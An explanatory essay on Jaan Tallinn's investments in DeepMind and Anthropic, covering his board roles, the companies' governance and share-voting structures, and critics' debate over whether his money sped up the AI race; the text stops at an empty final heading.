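# Jaan Tallinn on his investments in DeepMind and Anthropic

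## Why Tallinn bought shares in DeepMind

Jaan Tallinn (born 1972) is an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build Skype and who believes that advanced AI could end humanity. Since 2009 he has given money, time and public support to efforts to prevent that, while also buying shares in companies that develop advanced AI. These include DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and whose first large funding round Tallinn led in 2021. Both are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models of their day. Since 2023 Tallinn has explained in interviews and forum comments what he hoped to achieve as a shareholder, and people who share his fears have disputed whether his money helped.

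Tallinn ran a computer-games company before he worked on Kazaa, a file-sharing program, and then on Skype, which eBay bought in 2005 for $2.5 billion. Towards the end of his time at Skype he began reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was publishing a long series of essays, many on the dangers of AI. In April 2026 Tallinn recalled on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, that he wrote software to put the essays in order, concluded that Yudkowsky could write faster than he himself could read, and emailed him. They met in 2009. In *Pausing the AI Revolution*, a 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tallinn said he had looked for holes in Yudkowsky's arguments and found none. He told an audience at Effective Altruism Global in 2018 that the idea that mattered most to him was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that is good enough at AI research improves itself, the improved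 version does the same, and people end up with a system they can no longer turn off.

Tallinn gave money, but he thought his reputation was more useful. Academics who had been unmoved by arguments about the dangers of AI took them more seriously from someone with a record in practical software. The philosopher Huw Price said this was why he was persuaded. He and Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees. A couple of years later, Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, with the physicist Max Tegmark.

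### Two aims and one constraint

Tallinn also used the same reputation to buy into AI companies. Explaining what he wanted from these investments requires a few terms from start-up finance. A start-up raises money by selling new shares in rounds. The first large sale to outside investors is the Series A, followed by the Series B and Series C. Each round adds shares, so earlier holders own a smaller fraction of the company unless they buy again. The lead investor in a round negotiates the terms, above all the price, and usually puts in one of the largest sums; the other investors accept those terms. Some investors also get a board seat, which makes them directors with a vote on decisions such as whether to raise more money or replace the chief executive. Others get an observer seat, which lets them attend board meetings and speak, but not vote.

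By 2023 Tallinn had made about 180 investments, most of which he left to a small team. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he treated the handful of companies doing fundamental AI research differently, buying their shares to influence what happened inside them. He did not expect to judge these investments by their returns and thought of them as close to his philanthropy. But he said that money also helps a lab go faster, and he did not want to speed up work he considered dangerous, so he tried to hold just enough "to have a voice".

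In a 2024 interview, Tallinn said he invested to have a voice in the company and to keep shares from investors with no interest in safety. He also said that he must not accelerate the company, and that he avoided doing so by always being a small investor. That description fits DeepMind, but it fits Anthropic much less well because he led a funding round there.

The constraint also hinders the second aim. An investor displaces others only to the extent that he buys, and one who stops at 1% leaves the remaining 99% to whoever wants it. Displacement also requires that investors want more shares than the company is willing to sell. If a round is short of money, an extra investment displaces nobody and gives the company more to spend. Founders can still listen to a small shareholder, or even put him on the board, if they think he is worth hearing. So under a strict reading of the constraint, an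 investor has to rely mostly on his voice.

Tallinn designed his pitch to get founders to listen to him. In 2023, he said that he invests his own money and has no boss. A venture capitalist manages other people's money and answers to them, which makes it hard to turn down a profitable contract for moral reasons. Tallinn could give up profit if he thought that doing so was good for the world, and he promised to side with founders who felt uneasy about a deal, such as a defence contract. He said that founders usually liked this, which is understandable, since they gave up nothing in return. But the promise covered only his own conduct, so founders could still face commercial pressure from other shareholders.

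He doubted that a company could resist such pressure for long. At Effective Altruism Global he said that anyone who pursues both profit and the good of the world will have to trade one against the other, and that this was why almost all the organisations he supported were nonprofits. All these explanations date from 2018 or later, years after he bought the DeepMind shares, so they are better evidence of how he came to describe the policy than of what he was thinking when he bought.

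### The stake and the board seat

Demis Hassabis, a former games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. The company aimed to build artificial general intelligence, a machine with the breadth of human thought. Few investors took that goal seriously at the time, and Tallinn was not among the first who did. By his account, he had to walk up to Hassabis at a conference, probably in 2011, and the two later became friends.

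Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm, bought most of DeepMind's Series A. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby told Tim Ferriss that the firm got half of DeepMind for $2 million. Replying to a forum post with the line "DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel", Tallinn wrote that he had no part in the Series A, and that his investment fund joined the Series B and Series C and ended up with about 1% of the company.

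Shareholder records show how little that was. According to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, when Google bought DeepMind, Founders Fund held 4,490,487 of its 16,406,358 shares (about 27%) and Hassabis held 3,435,605 (about 21%). One per cent would be about 164,000 shares. Tallinn therefore kept to his constraint, at least with his own money, and displaced almost nobody.

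The Series C shows the other limit on displacement. The figures come from a detailed summary of Mallaby's book (tianpan.co, 2026). DeepMind wanted $65 million, with Founders Fund as lead investor. At first shares were so scarce that DeepMind offered Solina Chau, who invested for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, only $2.5 million of the round, though she wanted more. Then the partners at Founders Fund lost patience with a company that had no product, and withdrew as lead. Chau put in $13.6 million, Founders Fund put in $9.2 million, and the round closed at just over $25 million. A safety-minded buyer in the early weeks might have taken an allocation from Chau, who by this account cared about the science. After Founders Fund withdrew as lead, the round fell short of its target, so such a buyer would have displaced nobody. Tallinn does not say in his comment when his fund committed or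 how much it paid.

For about two years, Tallinn held roughly 1% of DeepMind's shares but had a fifth or a sixth of the votes on its board. He was a director as well as an adviser, the role given in the summary of Mallaby's book. According to Companies House's *Company Overview for DeepMind Technologies Limited*, the entry in the official British register, he became a director on 23 December 2011, the same day as Legg and Suleyman. The board then had five members, who were the three founders, Luke Nosek of Founders Fund, and Tallinn. A sixth director, Bart Swanson, joined in June 2013.

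How Tallinn used his board vote is much less clear. British companies file the names of their directors but keep their minutes private. When Tallinn told the story in 2023, he described the conference, the board seat, and how the seat made it easier to get into other AI companies, but he mentioned no decision that he had changed. DeepMind's founders also needed little persuading about the risks of AI. Legg had written about uncontrollable machines in his doctoral thesis, and in 2011 he called AI his "number one risk for this century". The founders might have been just as careful without Tallinn on the board.

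### The sale to Google

After its weak Series C, DeepMind would soon need money again. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, told Hassabis that he could spend most of a career building the computing power he needed, or use what Google already had. Facebook also made an offer. Elon Musk, another DeepMind shareholder, told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI. Musk worked with Nosek on a rival bid, but no offer from them reached the board. Google announced the purchase on 26 January 2014. Mallaby puts the price at $650 million; City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* gave much the same figure in pounds. At that price, Tallinn's 1% was worth about $6.5 million.

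Hassabis and Suleyman had refused to sell without three conditions, which the summary of Mallaby's book describes:

- an independent ethics and safety board of scientists, philosophers and other experts, with authority over the use of DeepMind's technology throughout Google;
- a ban on military uses;
- autonomy for DeepMind, which would stay in London and choose its own research.

Google accepted all three conditions. No technology company had agreed to anything like this in a purchase of that size, and if the board had worked, it would have given outsiders a say over one of the richest companies in the world. The board met once, and Google never disclosed who sat on it. Google later replaced it with general AI principles that allowed harmful uses where the company judged the benefits to be greater. The military ban weakened more slowly. In 2024 DeepMind researchers circulated a letter that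 protested against the company's military contracts and cited the 2014 promise. Hassabis had once made a governance structure a condition of the sale, but he has since said that "safety isn't about governance structures".

Tallinn may have encouraged the conditions, but Mallaby's book credits the two founders with them. He could not have enforced them. Companies House records list all six directors as leaving on 24 January 2014, two days before the announcement, and their replacements that day included an attorney at Google's California address. Tallinn no longer had a vote or any shares by the time the ethics board lapsed. He had used a defence contract as his example of a deal he would help a founder refuse, and such a contract did come up at DeepMind ten years after he left the board.

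This is a general weakness of influence through shares in a start-up. Most venture funds have to return money to their own investors within about ten years, so a start-up that succeeds is likely to be sold or listed on a stock exchange. Tallinn could wait, and had made that the point of his pitch, but his patience made little difference while others held 99% of the shares and the company was running out of cash. Even Nosek, whose firm held more than a quarter of DeepMind, could not put together an alternative to Google, so Tallinn probably could not have done so with 1%.

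The sale also made Tallinn's restraint as an investor look rather insignificant. DeepMind had raised a little over $50 million as an independent company. Mallaby told Ferriss that Google spent close to $10 billion on its research over the following decade, which averages nearly twenty times as much per year as all the earlier investors had put in together. By keeping his cheque small, Tallinn limited his own contribution to DeepMind's speed, but he had no control over how much the next owner would add.

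In 2023 Tallinn said that he still met Hassabis on about every second visit to London. Their friendship may well matter, since the head of a frontier lab can take advice from anyone he likes, but it gives Tallinn no rights, and outsiders cannot measure its influence.

### Hassabis's plan for a single leader

On Manifold in April 2026, Tallinn said that Hassabis's strategy was for a while to build a "comfortable lead" in AI, then at some point to stop and use that lead to make the situation safer. A lab two years ahead of everyone else can halt its most dangerous work for most of that time, study the systems it has, and still be in front when it starts again, but a lab only two months ahead can do very little before a less careful rival passes it. The plan therefore needed one lab to be well ahead and willing to stop.

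Tallinn said that this approach stopped working once OpenAI existed, followed by Anthropic and Musk's company xAI. Researchers move between the labs and take their ideas with them, so no lab gets far ahead. A company that slows down on its own drops out of the race without stopping it. According to Mallaby, the sale of DeepMind to Google helped create this competition. Musk had tried and failed to prevent the sale, which convinced him that Google needed a rival, and he and others founded OpenAI in December 2015.

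Tallinn gave this description of Hassabis's strategy years later, and it leaves out a difficulty unrelated to rivals. After 2014, DeepMind would have needed Google's consent, or at least its tolerance, to stop, and the ethics board that might have pressed for that decision had already lapsed. Tallinn said in the same interview that much of Hassabis's effort probably goes into Google's internal politics.

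Tallinn did not mention that he had led the first large funding round of Anthropic, one of the three companies he named. By his own chronology, the plan was already in trouble when OpenAI appeared, six years before he invested in Anthropic, so his investment cannot have started the trouble. But it did help establish another lab close to the front, and each such lab makes it harder for anyone to get a comfortable lead.

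## The 2021 Anthropic investment and how much say it gave him

Tallinn met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, before Anthropic existed, through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's research organisation. Amodei later worked on AI at Google and then at OpenAI, where he advanced the large language models that became ChatGPT. Semafor's 2023 article *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reports that Tallinn regularly met Amodei and others at OpenAI and offered to fund safety research there, but in the end gave OpenAI no money.

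Accounts differ on who approached whom about Anthropic. Semafor, which interviewed Tallinn, reported that he heard during the pandemic that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company, and got in touch immediately. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language retelling of a Forbes article, says that Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others. Both accounts may be right, since Amodei could have asked for money after Tallinn first contacted him. Tallinn would not tell Semafor what they discussed, but people familiar with the matter said that Amodei and his colleagues were starting the company partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety.

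Whether Tallinn displaced a less careful investor depends partly on the order of events. If he contacted Amodei before Amodei had begun to raise money, he was not yet taking anyone's place, and may have been encouraging Amodei to start the company. If Amodei came to him with a round already under way, it is more accurate to say that Tallinn was displacing another investor.

Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May that it had raised $124 million in a Series A round led by Tallinn. The other investors included James McClave, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and a nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic did not say how much each investor put in, so the size of Tallinn's share is not clear from the announcement. It said the money would fund research that needs a great deal of computing power, aimed at large AI systems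 that people can steer and understand.

### A small investor who led the round

In 2024 Tallinn said he avoided speeding up AI companies by always being a small investor, which is hard to reconcile with this deal. He may have owned only a small fraction of Anthropic even as lead investor, because a Series A normally sells only a minority of the shares. But his aim was to avoid speeding companies up, and a company's speed depends on how much money it gets and when.

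Anthropic's Series A, its first large round, raised more than twice what DeepMind had raised in total before Google bought it. If Tallinn had supplied only a tenth of the round, he would have put in $12.4 million, nearly a quarter of DeepMind's total.

Tallinn's investment was small compared with what Anthropic raised later. Anthropic had raised $141 billion in all by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's share-sale documents. The entire Series A was less than a tenth of 1% of that. But later investors were buying into a company with products and customers, whereas in May 2021 Anthropic had a research plan and a team with a good record at OpenAI. A million dollars probably sped up its work more then than in 2026. Anthropic also named Tallinn among the investors in its Series B, when the company had about 40 employees.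 Sam Bankman-Fried, then chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led that round.

Tallinn had doubts about the deal. "On the one hand, it's great to have this safety-focused thing," he told Semafor in 2023. "On the other hand, this is proliferation." He meant that a new lab adds a competitor to the AI race and so may speed everyone up.

A safety-focused lab can study the most dangerous systems only if it has them, and rivals will copy its precautions only if they take it seriously as a competitor. A lab that stayed well behind the others would add little to the race, but it would also be much less useful as an example. Anthropic did not plan to stay behind. Amodei said in the funding announcement that the company wanted to build "more capable, general, and reliable" systems. So Tallinn could see in 2021 that he was funding a competitor, and he judged that its founders' concern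 for safety made up for this.

### The board seat he declined

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round but did not want a board seat, although he had held one at DeepMind with about 1% of the shares. He explained on Manifold in April 2026 that he saw a seat at Anthropic as a conflict of interest that would have interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute.

The conflict is real, because a director has to act for the company, while the institute campaigns for limits on what AI companies may do. In its 2023 pause letter, the institute asked them to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. As a director, Tallinn would have overseen a company while campaigning to halt its main work. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the public's interests as well as shareholders', but that would hardly have let him treat the institute's campaign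 as company policy. However, the pause letter came two years after the deal, and Tallinn gave this explanation five years after the deal, so in 2021 he may have had a more general conflict in mind.

Declining the board seat spared Tallinn a director's duties, but he kept his shares, so he still stood to gain from Anthropic's growth while the institute campaigned to slow it. He also lost a vote on the board. If he thought a safety-minded investor could do some good there, that was a lot to give up for the freedom to campaign.

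Tallinn told Semafor that he wanted someone he trusted on Anthropic's board, "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about", and that he had argued for Luke Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser is a former executive director of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with ties to the effective altruism movement.

Muehlhauser did join the board. In an announcement that the Longterm Wiki dates to 29 May 2024, Anthropic said he had decided to step down to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, thanked him for helping the company through its first phase of growth. In the same announcement, Anthropic introduced a new director, Jay Kreps, who runs the data-infrastructure company Confluent, and praised his experience building large technology businesses.

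This is the clearest case of Anthropic doing something that Tallinn is known to have asked for. It is weak evidence of his influence, because the founders shared many of his concerns and might have chosen Muehlhauser anyway. Muehlhauser also could not act as Tallinn's delegate, since a director owes his duty to the company regardless of who proposed him. After Muehlhauser left, Tallinn had no say in choosing his successor.

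Whether Tallinn has an observer seat is less clear. On Manifold, Steve Hsu said that he had asked an AI about Tallinn's stake in Anthropic and that he thought there was also a permanent observer seat. Tallinn answered the rest of the question but neither confirmed nor denied this part. Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026) excerpts a New York Times article saying that Moskovitz, another Series A investor, served as a non-voting board observer. That makes it plausible that Tallinn had such a seat too, but an AI could also have confused the two men. If he does have the seat, it has not kept him well informed. He told Hsu that things at Anthropic now move so fast that they are hard to follow for anyone who, like him, is not "in town".

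### Access and persuasion

Tallinn uses the word "voice" for what he wanted from his shares, but the word doesn't distinguish between the several kinds of influence an investor can have. An investor has access if the people in charge will meet him and tell him what they are doing, persuasion if what he says sometimes changes their decisions, and control if he can get his way when they disagree with him.

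Tallinn has access to the people who lead the top AI companies, and he told Manifold that he was on good terms with them. He may not have needed to buy shares to get that access. He had regular meetings at OpenAI without owning any of it, and academics and founders had been listening to him since his Skype days. But he said in April 2026 that he had not spoken to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for about two years. An investment might have kept that relationship going, though Amodei's departure from OpenAI could explain the change just as well.

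It is harder to show that Tallinn influenced Anthropic through persuasion. The best test is a decision that he wanted and that put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic made one in the spring of 2026, when it delayed the release of Claude Mythos, then its most capable model. Tallinn was delighted. He said a lab normally has to release a strong model as quickly as possible because revenue and new investment depend on it. He hoped that once one company held back, the others would feel less pressure to rush. He called the delay the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies will not regulate themselves.

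Hsu asked Tallinn whether he had played a part in it. "Not directly," Tallinn said. He explained that as Anthropic grew, its board grew too, so each stakeholder had less and less say.

"Not directly" allows for an indirect role. Tallinn helped fund founders who worried about dangerous models, and five years later they held one back. But that influence would have come from choosing whom to fund, and he could have had it without ever speaking to them again. In 2023 he told Semafor that Anthropic had also delayed its first Claude chatbot over safety concerns, when it could have released it much earlier. He didn't claim credit in either case, which makes his account more believable, because an investor criticized for funding an AI lab has good reason to claim some.

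Delaying a release also addresses only part of what Tallinn fears. In the same interview, he described companies using their models' abilities to further their own research, which they can do with unreleased models.

Anthropic appears to have gone against Tallinn on recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI), the process that first alarmed him. Mowshowitz reads the company's share-sale documents as making it the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Dina reported in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (2026) that Tallinn told the BBC in December 2026 that AI training should pause. Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic did not intend to slow down except as part of an industry-wide arrangement. Tallinn could hardly object to that, because he takes the same view of slowing down alone. But it is difficult to see his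 influence in a business plan built on recursive self-improvement.

The way Anthropic is led may also make it harder for Tallinn to persuade than DeepMind. He told Manifold that Anthropic's seven co-founders had been fairly equal from the start and that the company probably ran more on consensus than the other labs. At a company with one dominant leader, a friend of that leader can change a decision in a private conversation, but at Anthropic Tallinn would have to convince several people, who could also talk each other out of agreeing with him.

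### Who controls Anthropic

Tallinn said on Manifold that if a company does not want to do something, "I don't think I can make them".

His explanation, that the board had grown, accounts for only a little of this. When Kreps joined in 2024, the board had four members. By 2026 Anthropic listed seven:

- Dario and Daniela Amodei;
- Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital;
- Kreps;
- Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix;
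- Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft;
- Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

Anthropic's board had seven members, only one more than DeepMind's had when Tallinn left it. But Tallinn was not a director of Anthropic, and the one person he was known to have argued for had left. A more conventional investor, Razavi, did have a vote. She is a partner at a venture capital firm, the kind of investor Tallinn contrasted himself with in his pitch to founders. Anthropic announced her appointment in connection with its Series C, and she was still on the board in 2026.

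Anthropic's legal structure matters more than the size of its board. At the close of its Series C, the company created a special class of shares for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust uses these shares to appoint directors, and its appointees became a majority of the board when Narasimhan joined. Anthropic made this arrangement two rounds after Tallinn's. A lead investor has the most bargaining power just before he commits his money, and the only thing Tallinn is known to have pressed for at Anthropic is Muehlhauser's seat. DeepMind's founders, by contrast, made an ethics board a condition of their sale to Google, although it helped them little.

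Anthropic then prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October, sets out who may vote on what:

| Holder | Share class | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Class T | Generally elects and removes a majority of the directors; no vote on other general matters |
| The seven co-founders, through a joint company | Class F, a single share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
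| Employees other than the co-founders | Class E | Votes on certain limited matters only |
| Ordinary investors | Class A | One vote per share on general matters |
| Mainly strategic business partners | Class N | No vote, except where the law requires one |

On general matters, everyone except the founders shares 49.9% of the vote. An investor with 5% of the Class A shares would have about 2.5% of the total vote. Even if all the other shareholders agreed with him, they would lose by 50.1 to 49.9 whenever the founders' company voted the other way. They also have no say in the trust's choice of directors. The founders do not need a large stake to keep this power. According to Dina (2026), in *‘Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth’*, a news report from September, each founder owned only about 2% of Anthropic, so together they held about 14%. Dina also reported that Anthropic was asking its existing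 shareholders to approve the founders' special class, and that the founders would keep control as long as at least three of them held a minimum stake.

The trust is a check on the founders, but perhaps not a strong one. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders would largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees together could overrule the trust. He expected the trust to take over once enough founders had left, and thought it looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

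Tallinn spoke to Hsu seven months before Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, so he had little say even before the founders' majority took effect. The founders can now outvote shareholders who press for profit at the expense of safety, so in one respect the new structure does for them what Tallinn had offered to do. But they can also outvote him, and if they decide to take a risk he thinks is reckless, he will have to persuade them not to.

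## Whether his money sped up the race

Tallinn has had little say over what Anthropic does, so the case for his investment depends largely on whether the company would have grown just as fast without him. In a forum discussion in 2025, he argued that it would have. He was replying to Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser, who had written an essay accusing Anthropic's founders of speeding up AI while presenting themselves as the careful ones. At OpenAI, Ellen wrote, Amodei had pushed to make language models bigger as fast as possible, and he and his colleagues had then started a company that competed with OpenAI on model capabilities. Ellen thought each step had lost so much time that nothing the founders did afterwards could make up for it. He named Tallinn among their wealthy backers.

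Tallinn said he often hears this criticism, usually from people who wrongly assume that AI would have advanced much more slowly without his money. He described his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He was open to improving it, but said any improvement had to take into account that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. In most of the alternative histories he could imagine, venture capitalists fund Anthropic from the start. He said any improvement also had to take into account that the amount he gives away depends on how rich he is, and that the world needs his giving more if AI advances quickly.

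If the first point is right, his investment did little harm. The other two concern the good it did. AI shares gain value when AI advances quickly, so a donor who holds them has the most money when he thinks safety work most needs it. But if the first point is wrong and his money brought dangerous AI much closer, a larger charitable budget afterwards would hardly make up for the harm.

### Whether other investors would have paid

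Ellen replied that without Tallinn and Moskovitz, Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up. Tallinn was certain it would not have, and wrote that the founders could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation and so for fewer shares. He thought they had chosen investors like him because they did not want venture capitalists' interest in profit to shape much of the early strategy. Ellen then accepted that they could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway.

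Ellen may have conceded too easily. Tallinn pointed out that venture capitalists had funded several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. But some of the best known, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, were founded after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when investors were far keener on language models. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, concluded that even in Silicon Valley, other investors and companies did not invest heavily in ever-larger models until then. Still, Anthropic's first round was $124 million, and investors could have provided that much without sharing OpenAI's enthusiasm.

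Six months after ChatGPT's release, backing Anthropic still seemed risky to a venture capitalist. Forbes reports that Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital led a $450 million round in May 2023, at a valuation of $5 billion. She wrote two long memos to persuade her partners, and the firm made the largest investment in its history. Razavi called it "a big leap of faith", but pointed out that the team had built GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. The founders already had that record when Tallinn invested, which supports his claim that someone else would have funded them. It is less clear that another investor would have done so as quickly or on the same scale.

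No venture capital firm led either of Anthropic's first two rounds. About a year after Tallinn's investment, Bankman-Fried's FTX invested $500 million, four times the total of the first round, for non-voting shares. Venture capitalists may have been unwilling to lead, or, as Tallinn's explanation suggests, the founders may not have wanted them to. A lead investor can also be harder to replace than other investors, as DeepMind found in its Series C.

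Anthropic would probably have existed without Tallinn, but it might have started later or with less money, in which case his investment sped it up. Even a short delay might have mattered. One of the people who left OpenAI with Amodei told Hao that they felt they were "on a clock", because the cost of training a leading model kept rising.

### Approval and recruitment

A venture capitalist's money would have bought the same computers, but a worried engineer would not have taken it as a sign that people who feared AI thought Anthropic was worth supporting. In a related discussion, another critic argued that most of Anthropic's early staff joined because people in AI safety seemed to endorse it, and that this endorsement accounted for much of the company's value. Tallinn thought it plausible that pointing to "aligned" investors had helped with early recruitment, but said this was unclear to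 him.

An Anthropic employee who objected strongly to Ellen's essay wrote that they joined in 2021 because the company seemed an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well. That fits the idea that early staff joined because they cared about safety. But the employee did not mention the investors, and the founders' reputations may have been enough to attract them.

Ellen also said that an investment looks like an endorsement and can make it harder to criticise the company later. Tallinn agreed. He said the appearance of endorsement had made him hesitate, and that he had discussed it at the time with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI. Ellen suggested that investors with doubts about a company should publish them before investing, so that engineers considering a job there would know what to watch for and the executives would be easier to hold to account.

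Tallinn did not say whether he would do this. He replied that, outside AI, he could not remember ever worrying that a start-up would do more harm than good. He thought so many venture capitalists dismiss the dangers of AI because they are too used to thinking of start-ups as good for the world to make an exception. But Tallinn did see Anthropic as a possible exception. His remark to Semafor about proliferation, made when he had owned the shares for two years, is the kind of doubt Ellen wanted investors to publish.

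Ellen also asked whether the safety work Tallinn's money had supported made up for the extra competition. Tallinn did not claim that it had. "Sign uncertainty sucks," he wrote, meaning that it is hard to act well without knowing whether the overall effect will be good or bad. He said the people who evaluate grants for him often argue about the same problem.

Tallinn does not think the world would be "obviously better" if he had declined to invest, though he allows that the difference might not have appeared yet. This is a much weaker claim than saying the investment did good. It might be enough to justify investing in an ordinary company, but Tallinn thinks AI could kill everyone, and one could reasonably ask for a stronger case before helping to start another lab.

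### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for many years about decision theory and the dangers of AI, had the same choice and declined. He said Anthropic invited him to invest in its initial round, at a valuation of $1 billion. He did not want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that its leaders were likely to be careful enough. He based his view of Amodei's attitude to safety on a private document in which Amodei set out his ideas about computing power. Dai also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

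Anthropic had invited several people from the same circles, and Dai suspected that it wanted their implicit approval. He also considered a kinder explanation, that it wanted people worried about AI to hold it to account. But as he remembered it, he would have invested through a special purpose vehicle, a company that pools several people's money to buy one set of shares, and its manager would have held the votes. Dai did not know the manager to be especially concerned about AI safety. Anthropic said that start-ups often arrange investments this way. Dai accepted that, but said other arrangements pass the votes on to the investors.

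One commenter replied to Dai with an argument much like Tallinn's defence. Investments from people like Dai were tiny compared with the rest of the money, the commenter said, so Dai could have invested and stated publicly that it was not an endorsement. The critic who had stressed recruitment disagreed, arguing that early money is harder to replace than later money and that an investor who speaks badly of a company is likely to be left out of its next round. But the same critic thought that at least one investor in Anthropic and other AI companies had plausibly made the right choice, though the critic did not name the investor.

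### One investor and five

Tallinn acknowledged that the criticism was fair "from the FDT perspective" and gave Dai's refusal as an example. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should consider what would happen if every agent reasoning in the same way made the same choice. If two exact copies of a person must each decide, without speaking, whether to cooperate, each should cooperate because the other will make the same choice. Causal decision theory, by contrast, counts only the effects of one's own act. Tallinn later explained that he uses "FDT" loosely, to mean thinking about how policies would apply to people in a similar position rather than about single acts.

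An example with invented numbers shows why this can change the answer. Five investors who worry about AI each plan to put $10 million into a new lab's $50 million round. If one drops out, other investors will supply $9 million of the missing $10 million. Each of the five is therefore 90 per cent replaceable, and declining alone would reduce the round by only $1 million, or 2 per cent.

If all five decline, the effect depends on how much other money is available. The total may be only $9 million, or it may be enough to replace $9 million of every $10 million withdrawn.

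| | Only $9 million available in total | $9 million available for every $10 million withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Round if one investor declines | $49 million | $49 million |
| Round if all five decline | $9 million | $45 million |
| Average reduction per investor if all five decline | $8.2 million | $1 million |

An investor who asks only what happens if he alone declines gets the same answer whether other money is scarce or plentiful. But if it is scarce, the five investors together are responsible for $41 million of the round, even though each could truthfully say he added only $1 million. If it is plentiful, considering them as a group changes very little. So even at the level of policy, the argument depends on how much venture capital was available to Anthropic in 2021.

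Dai rejected the label Tallinn had put on his decision not to invest. He said he was too confused about how to apply theories like FDT in practice, and relied mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. He also doubted that different people's choices are linked closely enough for FDT to matter. People differ in their tolerance for risk, their ethical views and their trust in others, so he suspected the right group for a typical human decision would be tiny, basically copies of oneself in other possible universes. Tallinn thought he and Dai could plausibly belong to the same group, but Tallinn invested and Dai declined, which rather supports Dai's view.

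The investors Anthropic approached could also have linked their choices by agreeing on them. Ellen thought they should have coordinated to keep another such company from getting started, although he recognised that this would have alienated the founders and meant giving up influence and profits. With an agreement, the investors would have had reason to consider the combined results of all five investing, without any special decision theory. They would also have had to count what they were giving up, because if all five invested and later gave their profits to safety work, the benefits would multiply as well as the harm.

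Displacement also depends on other money being available. In the example, a lone investor who puts in $10 million displaces $9 million of other money and adds $1 million. If venture capitalists were as ready to fund Anthropic as Tallinn says, his money did displace theirs. But his shares gave him little control over the company, so in that case the main effect of his investment was that he would get the profits instead of them.

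### What the profits can pay for

Someone later asked Dai whether he regretted passing up a roughly 350-fold return, which could have paid for a lot of good work. (The figure probably compares company valuations, and an investor's return would have been lower because later rounds added shares.) Dai said he did not. He found it hard to identify people or projects that he could be confident would not do more harm than good, and he had often regretted his earlier attempts to direct resources to others. He gave the example of MIRI, which he thought should have been campaigning for a pause when it was trying to build a safe AI itself. It now campaigns for a pause, but he worries that it is too confident about one kind of danger and neglects others. He thought that investing in Anthropic in order to give the money away would be justified only if the giving were clearly beneficial.

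Tallinn has more confidence in giving, and he has a record of doing it. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, he made a public commitment covering 2020 to 2024. He published an overview of his giving for each of those years, the last in April 2025, but the pledge page lists no overview for 2025. Ellen noted that grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of his main channels for giving, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Tallinn said those figures left out about half of his philanthropy.

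Ellen wondered why the grants were not larger, given Tallinn's wealth. Tallinn cited cryptocurrency prices and the difficulty of selling shares in private companies. So his Anthropic shares probably added little to his giving in those years, even as their paper value rose. He described the fund's money as "ridiculously contested", which suggests that good applicants could have used more of it.

A serious weakness in Tallinn's plan is that his shares are supposed to be most useful if AI advances quickly, but if it advances very quickly he may not be able to sell them in time. Another participant asked whether he expected to get any money out before it was too late. Tallinn admitted that on very short timelines his policy "does not work too well". Even when he can sell, the safety work he funds with the money will come years after any acceleration his investment caused.

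Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 removed much of this obstacle, although early shareholders often have to wait some months before they can sell. Ten days later Forbes.kz retold the Forbes article under a headline about how Anthropic had made one of its first investors a billionaire. Forbes reportedly valued Tallinn's stake at $18.3 billion. No sale or gift of those shares has come to light, and his published commitment ended almost two years before the listing.

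If the $41 million was about half of Tallinn's giving in 2024, $18.3 billion would last more than two centuries at that year's rate. Even 5 per cent of it would be over $900 million. Dai's objection gets harder to answer as the sums grow. A donor giving $80 million a year can choose the projects he understands best, but one trying to give ten times as much will have to fund people he knows less well or help create new organisations.

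### Whether the shares bias the giver

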